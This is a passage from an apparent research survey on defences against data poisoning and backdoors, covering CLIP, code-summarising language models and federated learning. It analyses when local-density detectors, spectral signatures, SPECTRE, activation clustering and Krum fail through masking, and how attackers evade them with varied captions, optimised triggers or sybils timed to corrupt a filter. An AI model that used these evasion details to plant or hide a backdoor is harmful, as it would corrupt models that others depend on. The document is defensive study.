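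Part of the mismatch may arise because the experiment measures success by AUC, whereas the lemma predicts average scores and assumes even spacing. In a real group, most members' nearest neighbours tend to lie towards the dense middle, which pushes the members' scores slightly above 1 even without clean neighbours. If this excess were consistently larger for poisoned images than for clean ones, the AUC could stay high. Counting how many of each poisoned image's 16 neighbours are also poisoned would distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the poisoned group is loose.

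The spread may also depend on whether the detector compares images or captions. Huang and colleagues compare images, and the poisoned ones share a trigger but may otherwise show anything. Chen, Li and colleagues compare captions, and find that poisoned captions cluster tightly because attackers build them from a few templates that name the same target. A neighbour-based detector might therefore fail at a much lower poisoning rate if it used caption embeddings instead of images.

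### An AUC near zero still carries a signal

In the poisoning-rate test, the AUC of LID fell to near 0%, compared with 63% for simplified LOF. An AUC near 0% means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so LID's scores still distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones.

The formula may explain this. An image counts as suspicious if its LID is high, which happens when all its neighbours are at nearly the same distance from it. This would be true of a lone poisoned image, because every clean image would be far away. If 15 of its neighbours lie at 95% of the k-distance and the last at 100%, its LID is about 21. If the batch contains more poisoned images and eight of those 15 neighbours are instead at 50% of the k-distance, the LID falls to about 2.7. Even when all 16 neighbours are poisoned, LID can remain low if the poisoned images differ from one another in fewer directions than clean images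 do.

Reversing the ranking would turn an AUC of 1% into 99%. But an operator who does not know the poisoning rate cannot tell whether to reverse it, because a lone poisoned image has a high LID and a grouped one has a low LID. Flagging both extremes would cover both cases, with more false alarms.

### Small batches may prevent masking

Even at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the full data set contains roughly 230 poisoned pairs, far more than the 16 needed to fill a neighbourhood. But a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.2 of them on average, so about four in five poisoned images are the only one in their batch, and it is practically impossible for one to share a batch with 16 others. At 0.1%, the average is still only two per batch.

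Random batches may therefore be preventing masking at these rates, as the subsamples do in isolation forest. Huang and colleagues do not test this inference. Someone could test it by scoring the same embeddings with k = 16 against all 2.3 million images. If the AUC stayed high, the poisoned images would be too spread out to mask one another even at full density. If it collapsed, that would mean the batches had been preventing masking.

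Batches cannot be the whole explanation, because at poisoning rates of 1% and 5% they contained more than 16 poisoned images and simplified LOF still detected them. Below roughly 0.5%, the small number of poisoned images in each batch is enough to prevent masking, while at 1% and 5% the group also has to be loose.

The instructions for the detection code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, point to the same dependence. They assume that a random batch reflects the poisoning rate of the whole data set, and suggest using a small clean reference set when that rate may not be low. They also say that larger batches are better. This makes sense at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, because more clean images improve the estimate of normal density, and a batch would need about 170,000 images to contain 17 poisoned ones. At 1%, a batch of 1,700 would contain about that many, so enlarging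 it without raising k could make masking worse.

The order of the data also matters, because poisoned pairs from one expired web domain may sit next to each other in a downloaded file. If an operator read the file in order and all 230 pairs fell into one batch, they would make up 11% of it, slightly more than in the test where simplified LOF failed. Shuffling the data before detection removes this risk.

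### The birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran the detectors on CC3M without poisoning it. Among the images with high scores, they found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". As far as anyone knows, nobody planted them. They make up about 0.03% of the data set, three times the share needed for an almost perfect deliberate attack.

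In *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested whether models had learned a backdoor from these pictures. They reconstructed trigger patterns from their own CLIP model and from one released by the open-source project OpenCLIP and trained on a larger collection, CC12M. They then added a reconstructed pattern to every image in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and gave the OpenCLIP model the cake caption as an extra class. The model chose that caption for 98.8% of the images.

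This shows that the pattern controls the model, but not how much the repeated pictures contributed. Researchers can often construct a pattern that misleads a model that has no backdoor, so the natural control is a pattern built in the same way for a caption that appears only once. Repetition is still a plausible cause, because 798 copies of one picture with one caption are very close to what an attacker would add. Similar cases may occur in other models. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports features in OpenAI's official CLIP model that behave like backdoors although nobody injected them.

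The cakes also indirectly support the idea that batches prevent masking. In the full data set, each cake picture has 797 near-copies, so with k = 16 its neighbours would all be other cakes and its simplified LOF would be close to 1. A random batch of 2,048 contains only 0.7 of these near-copies on average. About half the cakes would be alone in their batch, and the rest would usually have one or two near-copies with them. The detector could therefore flag a group almost 50 times larger than k.

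Some images with high scores were not backdoored. Many of these were placeholders that websites return when the original picture is unavailable, paired with captions that still describe the missing picture. Removing them would probably improve the training data, but someone looking for an attack would have to separate them from the poisoned images. The density score does not distinguish the two, because both are isolated within their batch.

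### Follow-up studies

Two studies from 2026 compare new methods with local-density detection, and their results disagree sharply. Chen, Li and colleagues report that DAO had an average AUC of 92.9% over nine attacks on CC3M at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They also found that it caught between 93% and 98% of poisoned pairs on the five attacks they tested at rates from 0.3% to 0.6%.

These figures are weak evidence of replication. Four of the nine AUCs match, to two decimal places, those that Huang and colleagues published for a ViT, although Chen, Li and colleagues say they used a ResNet-50. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For the patch attack, they report that DAO caught every poisoned pair while wrongly flagging 2.06% of clean ones, which implies an AUC of at least 97.9%, but they give 95.3%. For the blended trigger, the same calculation gives a minimum of 96.7%, but they report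 84.5%.

Even if the figures were sound, the comparison would be a weak test of the k rule, because at a poisoning rate of 0.6% a batch of 2,048 contains about 12 poisoned pairs, fewer than 16. Chen, Li and colleagues tested rates up to 10% only with their own method, CASCADE. It selects the 100 pairs whose caption fits the image worst, treats them as a sample of the poison, and looks for other captions that resemble them. The AUC was above 99% for all eight attacks at 2% and between 96.8% and 98.1% at 10%. CASCADE uses the tight grouping of poisoned captions as a clue, so an attacker would want to vary them. When Chen, Li and colleagues gave the poisoned pairs independently written captions and a trigger optimised to make the images resemble the target, the average AUC fell from 98.7% to 93.9%.

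In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a far worse result for a baseline they call Detect-CLIP, which, judging by its name, is Huang and colleagues' detector. On the patch attack, it caught 4.8% of poisoned pairs and flagged 4.95% of clean ones, so it did no better than random selection. Over 19 attacks, it caught an average of 7.4% of poisoned pairs and flagged 3.8% of clean ones.

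The choice of encoder could explain the gap. Huang and colleagues embed the images with the model that was trained on the poisoned data and has learned the trigger. Li and colleagues study filtering before training, and their own method uses a fixed public encoder that was not trained on the trigger. If Detect-CLIP used that public encoder too, a small patch would barely change an image's embedding, and the poisoned images would stay scattered among clean ones. The failure would then come from the embedding rather than from masking, and changing k would not fix it. Local density would also work only for someone who has already trained a backdoored model and is willing to clean the data and retrain.

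TraceGuard looks for traces that poisoned pairs leave when many of them share a target, such as repeated phrases and images whose neighbours have unrelated captions. It caught 98.4% of poisoned pairs on average and removed 5.4% of clean ones. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for one attack, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried between zero and 5%. At 20%, it removed enough to cut the attack's success rate to 4%. Simplified LOF with a fixed k, by contrast, does worse at high poisoning rates.

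A filter that catches most poisoned pairs may still not stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisoned pairs in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time after training on the filtered data. The same could happen in Huang and colleagues' test at a 5% poisoning rate, despite an AUC of 99.87%, because the data contained about 115,000 poisoned pairs. A filter that missed only 0.2% of them would leave 230, which is enough for an almost perfect attack on CLIP if the missed pairs are as effective as the rest.

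## Experiments: filters that use the spread of the data

The extra variance that a poisoned group adds to the data can hide the group from the Mahalanobis distance, but some backdoor filters look for that variance directly. Larger groups are usually easier for these filters to find.

### Spectral signatures step by step

The best-known filter of this kind comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It needs no clean data and works as follows:

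1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Take the embeddings of all training examples with one label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred embeddings vary most.
4. Score each example x by its squared distance from the mean m along that direction: score(x) = ((x − m) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which the operator has to supply.
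6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the classifier from scratch on what remains.

The method provably works if the gap between the clean and poisoned means is large enough. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and a fraction e of the examples with the target label are poisoned. If the squared gap is at least 6σ²/e, there is a cutoff with less than a fraction e of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction e of the poisoned examples below it.

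With 500 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples, e is 9.1% and the gap must be at least 8.1σ. With 125 poisoned examples, the gap must be at least 15.7σ. Smaller groups therefore need to be farther away, which is the reverse of masking. They add less variance, so the direction toward them is harder to find.

The 2018 experiments used CIFAR10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to the 5,000 clean images of one class. Across 16 main runs, the filter missed at most 57 poisoned images. In that worst case, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. Raising the number of poisoned images from 250 to 500 never increased the number the filter missed. The filter did not work on raw pixels, so it depends on training to amplify the trigger.

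### When normal data vary more in another direction

The filter relies on poisoned examples being separated from clean ones in the direction of greatest variance. Suppose that clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and that a poisoned group with the same spread is centred 10 units away along B. The variance along A is 9. If 2% of the examples are poisoned, the variance along B is only 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 100, or about 3, so the filter uses A, where poisoned and clean examples look the same. If 10% are poisoned, the variance along B rises to 10, so the filter uses B and detects the group.

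This failure occurs because the signal is too weak compared with the normal variation, not because of masking. A lone poisoned example would be no easier to find, and adding more poisoned examples eventually reveals the group.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* includes one test of this weakness. It merges cats and dogs into a single class called "pets", which should increase the normal variation, yet the filter removed every poisoned car labelled as a pet in all eight runs. But a varied class is a problem only if its variation exceeds what the poisoned group adds, and these runs used at least 5% poisoning.

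### Why dividing by an ordinary covariance does not help

A natural remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction, but it can hide the poisoning if the covariance estimate includes the poisoned examples, as an ordinary estimate does. In the example with 2% poisoning, dividing by the clean standard deviations, 3 and 1, would give a variance of 1 along A and about 3 along B, so B would stand out. Whitening with the ordinary estimate divides B by the square root of 3 instead, which makes both variances exactly 1, so B no longer stands out.

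Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, turn this into a general counterexample. Their clean data have a large variance in every direction except one, and all the poisoned examples sit at a single point along that narrow direction. As printed, the construction lets the variance in the narrow direction grow with the others. This would bring the poisoned examples closer to the clean data, relative to the spread of the clean data in that direction, so the variance there must also be kept small.

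With numbers of our own, suppose there are 100 dimensions. The clean data have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the narrow direction and 10 in the others. The poisoned group makes up 5% of the data and lies 1 unit away, or 10 clean standard deviations. Three versions of the filter then behave as follows:

- **No whitening.** The variance is about 0.06 in the narrow direction and 95 in the others. The filter chooses one of the others, where the poisoned examples lie at the centre. It removes only clean examples, and if it removes 7.5% of the data, the poisoned share rises from 5% to 5.4%.
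- **Ordinary whitening.** All directions now have the same variance, so the filter's choice is arbitrary. The group's distance has shrunk from 10 standard deviations to 4, and an arbitrary direction in 100 dimensions typically captures about a tenth of that. The poisoned examples are again near the centre.
- **Whitening with the clean covariance.** The narrow direction has about six times the variance of any other. The filter chooses it and finds the poisoned examples 10 standard deviations out.

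Only the ordinary whitening involves masking, through the same effect as in the classical Mahalanobis distance.

### SPECTRE and the QUE score

An operator does not know the covariance of the clean data, but can try to estimate it robustly. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) introduced SPECTRE for this purpose in *Defense against backdoor attacks via robust covariance estimation*. They noted that earlier methods work only when a significant fraction of the data is corrupted.

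SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions by keeping only the directions with the most variance, typically up to 100. In its CIFAR10 experiments, the embeddings had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 clean images, far too few for a robust covariance estimate in the full space. Keeping too few directions may discard the one that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones, but keeping too many may include directions in which the clean data are far from Gaussian, which makes the robust estimate unreliable.

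The robust estimator starts with the ordinary covariance. It looks for combinations of coordinates that vary more than a Gaussian with that covariance would allow, removes the cases with the most extreme values, and repeats. SPECTRE whitens all the data with the result and calculates a quantum entropy (QUE) score for each example:

QUE(h) = hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp[α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1)]

Here h is the whitened embedding, C is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and I is the identity matrix, which represents a variance of 1 in every direction. The score is a weighted average of squared distances along different directions, with more weight on those that still have extra variance. All directions count equally when α is 0, and only the direction of greatest variance counts when α is very large.

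Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. Suppose the whitened data have a variance of 3 in one of 20 directions and 1 in the others. The first direction then gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and the others get 1 each, so the first has 74% of the total weight. This compromise is useful because poisoned examples sometimes vary along many directions, and the direction of greatest variance may then not point from the clean data's centre towards the poisoned examples. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, it was 36 degrees off.

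### Results by attack and number of poisoned examples

The comparison used CIFAR10 with 5,000 clean images in the target class. The attacks changed one pixel, changed a different pixel in each of three parts of the poisoned data, or added stripes. Another attack kept the images' correct labels but used a generative model to distort the images so that the classifier would rely on the trigger. The table shows how many poisoned images each filter removed. The filters in the two right-hand columns use the same score but estimate the covariance differently.

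| Attack | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | QUE, ordinary covariance | QUE, robust covariance (SPECTRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Stripes | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Stripes | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
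| Stripes | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Correct labels | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct labels | 250 | 47 | 239 | 250 |
| Correct labels | 125 | 28 | 124 | 125 |

The difference between the two right-hand columns is the best evidence of masking here. Both columns use the same images and embeddings, so the ordinary estimate must have made many poisoned images look less unusual. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the robust estimate raises the number removed from 51 to 124. But some of this gain may come from ignoring stray clean images, since a robust estimator removes those too. The experimenters know which images are clean, so they could separate the two effects by computing an ordinary covariance from those images alone.

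Within each attack, however, both spectral signatures and the QUE score with ordinary covariance in most cases removed a smaller share of the poisoned images as their number fell. Masking alone would produce the opposite trend. A weak signal is the more likely cause, because fewer poisoned images add less variance and the model may also learn the trigger less strongly. Without a defence, the one-pixel attack succeeded 94% of the time with 500 poisoned images and 63% of the time with 125.

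A filter that removes the wrong images can make an attack stronger. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed about 188 images, all of them clean. After retraining, the attack succeeded 83% of the time instead of 63%.

SPECTRE also failed in some tests on nine other pairs of source and target classes. It removed at least 118 of 125 one-pixel images for every pair, but when there were 125 three-pixel images, it removed one or none for three of the pairs. For dogs labelled as cats, the attack then succeeded 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images by the layer they examined, in which case a better covariance estimate could not separate them.

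*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) independently found similar limits when it applied SPECTRE to distilled data sets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but not on CIFAR10. On STL10, another set of photographs, its accuracy never exceeded 50%. Distillation changes the data so much that these failures do not show whether masking occurred.

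### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. The server cannot inspect the training examples, and some devices may belong to an attacker. Wang and colleagues adapted SPECTRE to filter devices by the average embedding of each device's examples with the target label.

They first prove that this can work if the clean and poisoned embeddings are Gaussian. If a fraction a of the devices is malicious and the groups are far enough apart, the filter reduces the malicious fraction to at most a constant times a³, or a higher power of a. When the poisoned embeddings vary little, the required gap, in standard deviations of the clean embeddings, grows roughly with the square root of log(1/a). Reducing the malicious fraction from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the required gap by about 1.4, compared with 3.2 under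 the condition for spectral signatures.

The theorem requires the number of devices to grow with d²/a³, where d is the number of dimensions and a is the malicious share. With 32 dimensions and a malicious share of 10%, that is about a million devices even before constants and logarithms, but the experiments used 50 per round.

Filtering alone failed over time in the experiments. With only 3% of devices malicious, the attack eventually succeeded almost every time against every existing defence tested on handwritten digits over 12,000 rounds. SPECTRE lasted longest. Wang and colleagues call this failure "backdoor leakage". A filter misses a few malicious updates in each round, and their effects accumulate. Leakage does not require masking, because it would occur even if the filter's miss rate were constant and very low.

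Their solution, shadow learning, trains a second model on filtered updates and stops training before it learns the backdoor. Whenever the main model chooses the target label, the second model makes the final decision. After 1,200 rounds, the attack success rates were as follows:

| Data and malicious share | SPECTRE alone | Shadow learning with SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 15% | 99% | 0.7% |
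| Handwritten digits, 45% | 100% | 5% |
| CIFAR10, 15% | 76% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR10, 45% | 91% | 19% |

These results support combining filtering with early stopping, but not using robust covariance by itself. The filter also received the true malicious share, which a real server would not have.

Two further tests help explain why the filter fails. When devices held digits from different writers and sent one average over all their examples, the attack succeeded 57% of the time at a malicious share of 15%, compared with 3% when they sent an average for the target label only. Mixing in other labels probably hid the signal in normal variation, so the first result is another failure caused by a weak signal.

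In the other test, the attacker concentrated malicious devices in the 30 rounds when the server was fitting its filter. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time as long as the malicious share in that window stayed below 40%. Above 40%, success rose as the filter became more corrupted, until the share reached about 60%. Past that point, success fell because the attacker had too few devices left for later rounds. The rise is closer to masking, because the added malicious devices distort the standard the filter uses to detect them.

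### When the poisoning rate is unknown

Most of these tests base the filter's removal budget on the true poisoning rate. An operator who guesses too low a rate cannot remove all the poison, even with a perfect ranking. The attack in *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) has a nominal rate of 10%, but its detection test on moving-digit data contains 592 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, a rate of 16.5%. The test bases the budget on the 16.5% rate. With the usual factor of 1.5, a budget based on 10% would be about 539 examples, too small to remove all 592.

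Overestimating the number of poisoned images makes the filter remove more clean data. As written, the spectral-signature algorithm applies its removal budget to every class because it is not told which one the attacker chose. With 500 poisoned images and ten classes, it would remove 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. That may do little harm on CIFAR10, but it could delete much of a small legitimate group.

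Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, avoided using the true rate by always removing 10% or 15% of the data. They poisoned models that summarise computer code, so that a trigger in the code produced a fixed, false summary. Even 1% poisoning made the attack succeed 100% of the time. They tested 252 combinations of attack and filter settings, including different numbers of directions for the score.

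At 1% poisoning, filters that used at least ten directions reduced the average success rate to 11%, while those that used one to three left it at 98%. A weak signal would produce this pattern, since the direction that leads to the poison may rank well below the direction of greatest variance. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions looked slightly better, but the differences were well within the margins of error.

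The filters did much worse at 10% poisoning, where the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time on average. Masking need not be the cause, because a filter could rank the poison well and still fail. If it removed 10% of the data and caught nine tenths of the poison, about 1.1% of the remaining data would be poisoned, which is enough for the attack. Consistent with this, Le and colleagues found that the share of poison removed predicted the attack's success poorly, while the share of the remaining data that was clean predicted it much better.

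In six of nine scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one, with 5% poisoning, better settings reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 4%. But finding them required retraining the model and testing it against the known trigger, which an operator could not do. The quality of normal summaries changed little, although at 1% poisoning a filter that removes 15% of the data must discard at least 14 clean examples for every poisoned one.

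*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tests spectral signatures on attacks without an explicit trigger. The filter improved as the poisoning rate rose, but even at 20% poisoning its best F1 score was only 0.34. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are correct. On clean data, the filter flagged about 10% of the examples. The improvement with more poison again suggests a weak signal rather than masking.

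### When half of the target class is poisoned

In September 2026, Tamang's *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reported the opposite trend for spectral signatures on small chest X-rays and CIFAR10. The AUC fell as the poisoning rate rose. On CIFAR10 it fell to 54.5%, barely better than chance, while the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Tamang does not explain the fall.

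Part of it comes from how the test measures success. Tamang converts each score to a percentile within its class, then compares poisoned images with clean images from all classes. If half of the target class is poisoned, even a perfect filter can only place the poisoned images in the top half of that class, while clean images in other classes span all percentiles. The AUC on CIFAR10 would then be at most about 78%. We calculated the last two columns below from the reported figures and class sizes.

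| Data and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Reported AUC | Highest possible AUC | AUC within target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | about 100% |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 94.0% | 94.1% | about 100% |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 99% |
| CIFAR10, 1% | 9% | 93.4% | 95.9% | 97% |
| CIFAR10, 5% | 33% | 81.1% | 85.1% | 94% |
| CIFAR10, 10% | 50% | 54.5% | 77.8% | 58% |

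On the X-rays, the filter therefore worked almost perfectly at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR10, it failed only when half of the target class was poisoned, probably because the poisoned images pulled the class mean halfway towards themselves. The score measures distance from that mean, so poisoned and clean images would have scored about the same, despite being on opposite sides of it.

A simple model gives a similar pattern. If the two groups are equally wide and six standard deviations apart along the chosen direction, the AUC is nearly 100% when 9% of the class is poisoned, 92% at 33%, and 50% at 50%. At 50%, the direction of greatest variance still separates the groups well, but the distance from the mean no longer does.

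This is masking in the strict sense, since the poisoned images make each other look less unusual. It is also swamping, because the clean images move away from the mean. The evidence is not conclusive, because Tamang trained a new model at each rate, so the embeddings may also have changed. Rescoring the same embeddings after deleting most of the poisoned images would test the explanation.

Measuring distances from the mean of a few verified images could solve this problem. A robust estimate of the centre would be unreliable here because neither half of the class is a majority.

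## Experiments: defences that look for the group itself

The filters described so far score each example separately. Other defences sort the data into clusters and then decide whether each cluster is harmful. They work better when the harmful examples are tightly grouped, because a compact group is easier to separate from the rest. They can still fail if the clustering does not separate the group, or if the wrong cluster is labelled harmful.

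### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, compresses the activations of each class to ten dimensions and then uses k-means to split them into two clusters. K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the result depends heavily on the test used to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The first is based on the size of the smaller cluster, and the second on the silhouette score, which is higher when the clusters are better separated. The third retrains the model without the suspect cluster and then uses the new model to classify that cluster. The new model should give most clean examples their existing label, but it should classify stop signs that an attacker labelled as speed limits as stop signs. The table shows the results for ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

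| Test | Clean classes | Poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 30% to 47% | 9% to 29% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Examples given their own label, divided by those given the most common other label | 3.5 to 315 | 0 to 0.13 |

Retraining gave by far the clearest separation, but it relies on the poisoned examples having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so the retrained model would probably reproduce them and the cluster would pass as clean.

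Chen and colleagues also checked whether legitimate subgroups confuse the method. They merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. K-means could have separated the 7s from the 8s, but it separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the network never had to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8. A monitor that uses a general-purpose embedding would lose this advantage, because these embeddings are meant to preserve differences between subjects.

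Others have had less success with the method. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested it on CIFAR10 with 1.5% of the training images poisoned and relabelled, which is about 13% of the target class if the images came evenly from all classes. The model classified 19.9% of triggered test images correctly without a defence, and 19.7% after activation clustering and retraining. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* notes that the method often depends on an explicit trigger. Activation clustering is still used alongside other methods. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) combines it with spectral signatures and treats as suspicious anything that either method flags.

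### Density clustering with a test on the cluster centres

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, replace both the clustering step and the decision step. Their method needs a small trusted reference set with examples of every class:

1. For each class, reduce the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep close neighbours together.
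2. Cluster the result with DBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters itself. The minimum number of cases for a dense region is 20. Treat any case that DBSCAN labels as noise as poisoned.
3. Average the original embeddings in each cluster to find its centre, then subtract the average embedding of the trusted examples of that class.
4. Add this difference to the embeddings of trusted examples from the other classes, and let the last part of the network classify them. If enough of them switch to the cluster's class, treat the whole cluster as poisoned.

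Suppose a trigger raises one coordinate of the embedding from about 0 to 4. In a clean-label attack, subtracting the trusted average cancels what the poisoned images share with normal members of their class, leaving a difference of about 4 in that coordinate. Adding this difference to the embedding of any other image has much the same effect as adding the trigger to the image. A legitimate subgroup also differs from its class average, but adding that difference to the embeddings of images from other classes should rarely change their predicted class. The test therefore measures a group's effect on the model, which a density score cannot do.

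Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST digits with a small square trigger and changed labels. They set each method's threshold in advance, aiming to flag 5% of trusted images.

| Poisoned share of target class | Activation clustering: AUC | Activation clustering: poison caught | Density clustering: AUC | Density clustering: poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 56% | 0% | 95% | 91% |
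| 5% | 63% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| 9.6% | 76% | 40% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 99.7% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 35.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 55% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

### Groups that are too small

Activation clustering does badly at low poisoning rates because k-means splits the data where doing so most reduces the squared distances to the cluster centres. Suppose, as an idealised case, that the clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and a compact poisoned group makes up a share e of the class. K-means will then separate the group, rather than cut the clean data in half, only if the group is more than about 0.8/√e from the clean data's centre. That distance is about 2.5 standard deviations at a share of 10% and 5 at a share of 2.5%.

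Here, adding poisoned examples makes the group easier to find, which is the opposite of masking. Spectral signatures fail on small groups for a similar reason. According to *GradSentry* (2026), many defences that filter training data, including newer ones for language models, depend on the quantity and density of the data, especially when the clean and poisoned groups are very unequal in size.

DBSCAN can find much smaller groups, but fewer than 20 poisoned images still cannot form their own cluster. If they are isolated, DBSCAN labels them as noise and the method flags them, along with any rare legitimate images. If they lie beside clean images, they may join a clean cluster and hardly move its centre. In a cluster of 1,500, for example, 15 poisoned images would shift the centre by 1% of the trigger's effect. The experiments do not test groups this small, because the lowest rate in the table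 amounts to about 150 poisoned images.

### Groups that pass as the majority

At a poisoned share of 55%, activation clustering still separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly, but it flags the smaller cluster, which now contains the clean images, so its AUC is close to 0%. This counts as masking because a poisoned image that the method would catch at 19% escapes at 55% due to the other poisoned images. The false alarms on clean images count as swamping, since the harmful group has become the standard for what is normal. The method fails because it assumes that the attacker controls less than half of the class, not because a mean or variance is distorted.

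It can fail well before that point. At 35.9%, the ranking was nearly perfect, but the method caught nothing because the smaller cluster was above the size limit and both clusters passed as clean. An operator who raised the limit to catch this attack would risk flagging clean classes, because those can also split into clusters of 30% and 70%.

The ranking does not always reverse when 55% of the images are poisoned. On traffic signs, activation clustering had an AUC of 87% at that share. A perfect split between clean and poisoned images would have reversed the ranking, so the clusters cannot have matched those two groups. An AUC of about 87% would result if roughly three quarters of the poisoned images formed the smaller cluster and the rest joined the clean images.

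Density clustering still works at 55% because it compares each cluster with trusted examples rather than with the rest of the class.

### Krum: selecting updates that lie close together

The same choice between trusting and suspecting similarity arises in federated learning, where an attacker may control several of the devices, or clients, that send updates to the server. These attacker-controlled clients are called sybils. Of two well-known defences, Krum selects updates that are close to many others, while FoolsGold reduces the weight of updates that are too alike.

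*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduces Krum by showing why simpler rules fail. One malicious client can defeat averaging, and two can defeat a rule that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose eight honest updates are close to 0, one malicious update is at 100 and another is at 11.1. The mean is then about 11.1, and the rule always picks the update closest to the mean, so it selects the second malicious update. This is a clear case of masking, because the first malicious update makes the second look central.

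Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. With n clients, at most f of them malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the selected update points in roughly the right direction on average if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest updates vary little. The condition on n agrees with the k rule for neighbour-based detectors. It prevents a malicious group from filling its own neighbourhoods, because at least two of the neighbours used to score each malicious update must be honest.

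The condition on variation matters just as much. Take ten honest clients and five sybils with identical updates, each 10 units from every honest update. With f = 5, Krum uses eight neighbours:

| Distance between honest updates | Score of an honest update | Score of a sybil | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 1² = 8 | 4 × 0² + 4 × 10² = 400 | an honest update |
| 10 | 8 × 10² = 800 | 4 × 0² + 4 × 10² = 400 | a sybil |

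The number of sybils is within the limit in both rows, but the honest clients in the second row vary too much. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives an error bound for a slightly modified Krum that depends on this variation. With n clients, f of them attackers, the squared error is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared spread of the honest updates. For 100 clients, the multiplier is 6.75 with 10 attackers, 18 with 40 and 153 with 49.

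Honest clients often differ because each trains on its own data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) tested Krum on MNIST with no attackers. Accuracy was 98% when the clients' data were alike and 90% when they were not. Mixing the updates before applying Krum reduces their differences, but *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that this can lower the breakdown point.

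Operators often use MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of selecting one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with error bounds never worse than Krum's.

### FoolsGold: reducing the weight of updates that are too alike

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, start from the observation that sybils share a goal, while honest clients have different data. FoolsGold works as follows:

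1. Add up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. Measure the similarity between the totals of every two clients by the angle between them. Totals that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity of about 0.
3. If a client resembles another that has an even closer match elsewhere, reduce the similarity counted against the first client. This protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
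4. Subtract each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 to get its weight. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 1, then push low weights towards 0 and high ones towards 1.

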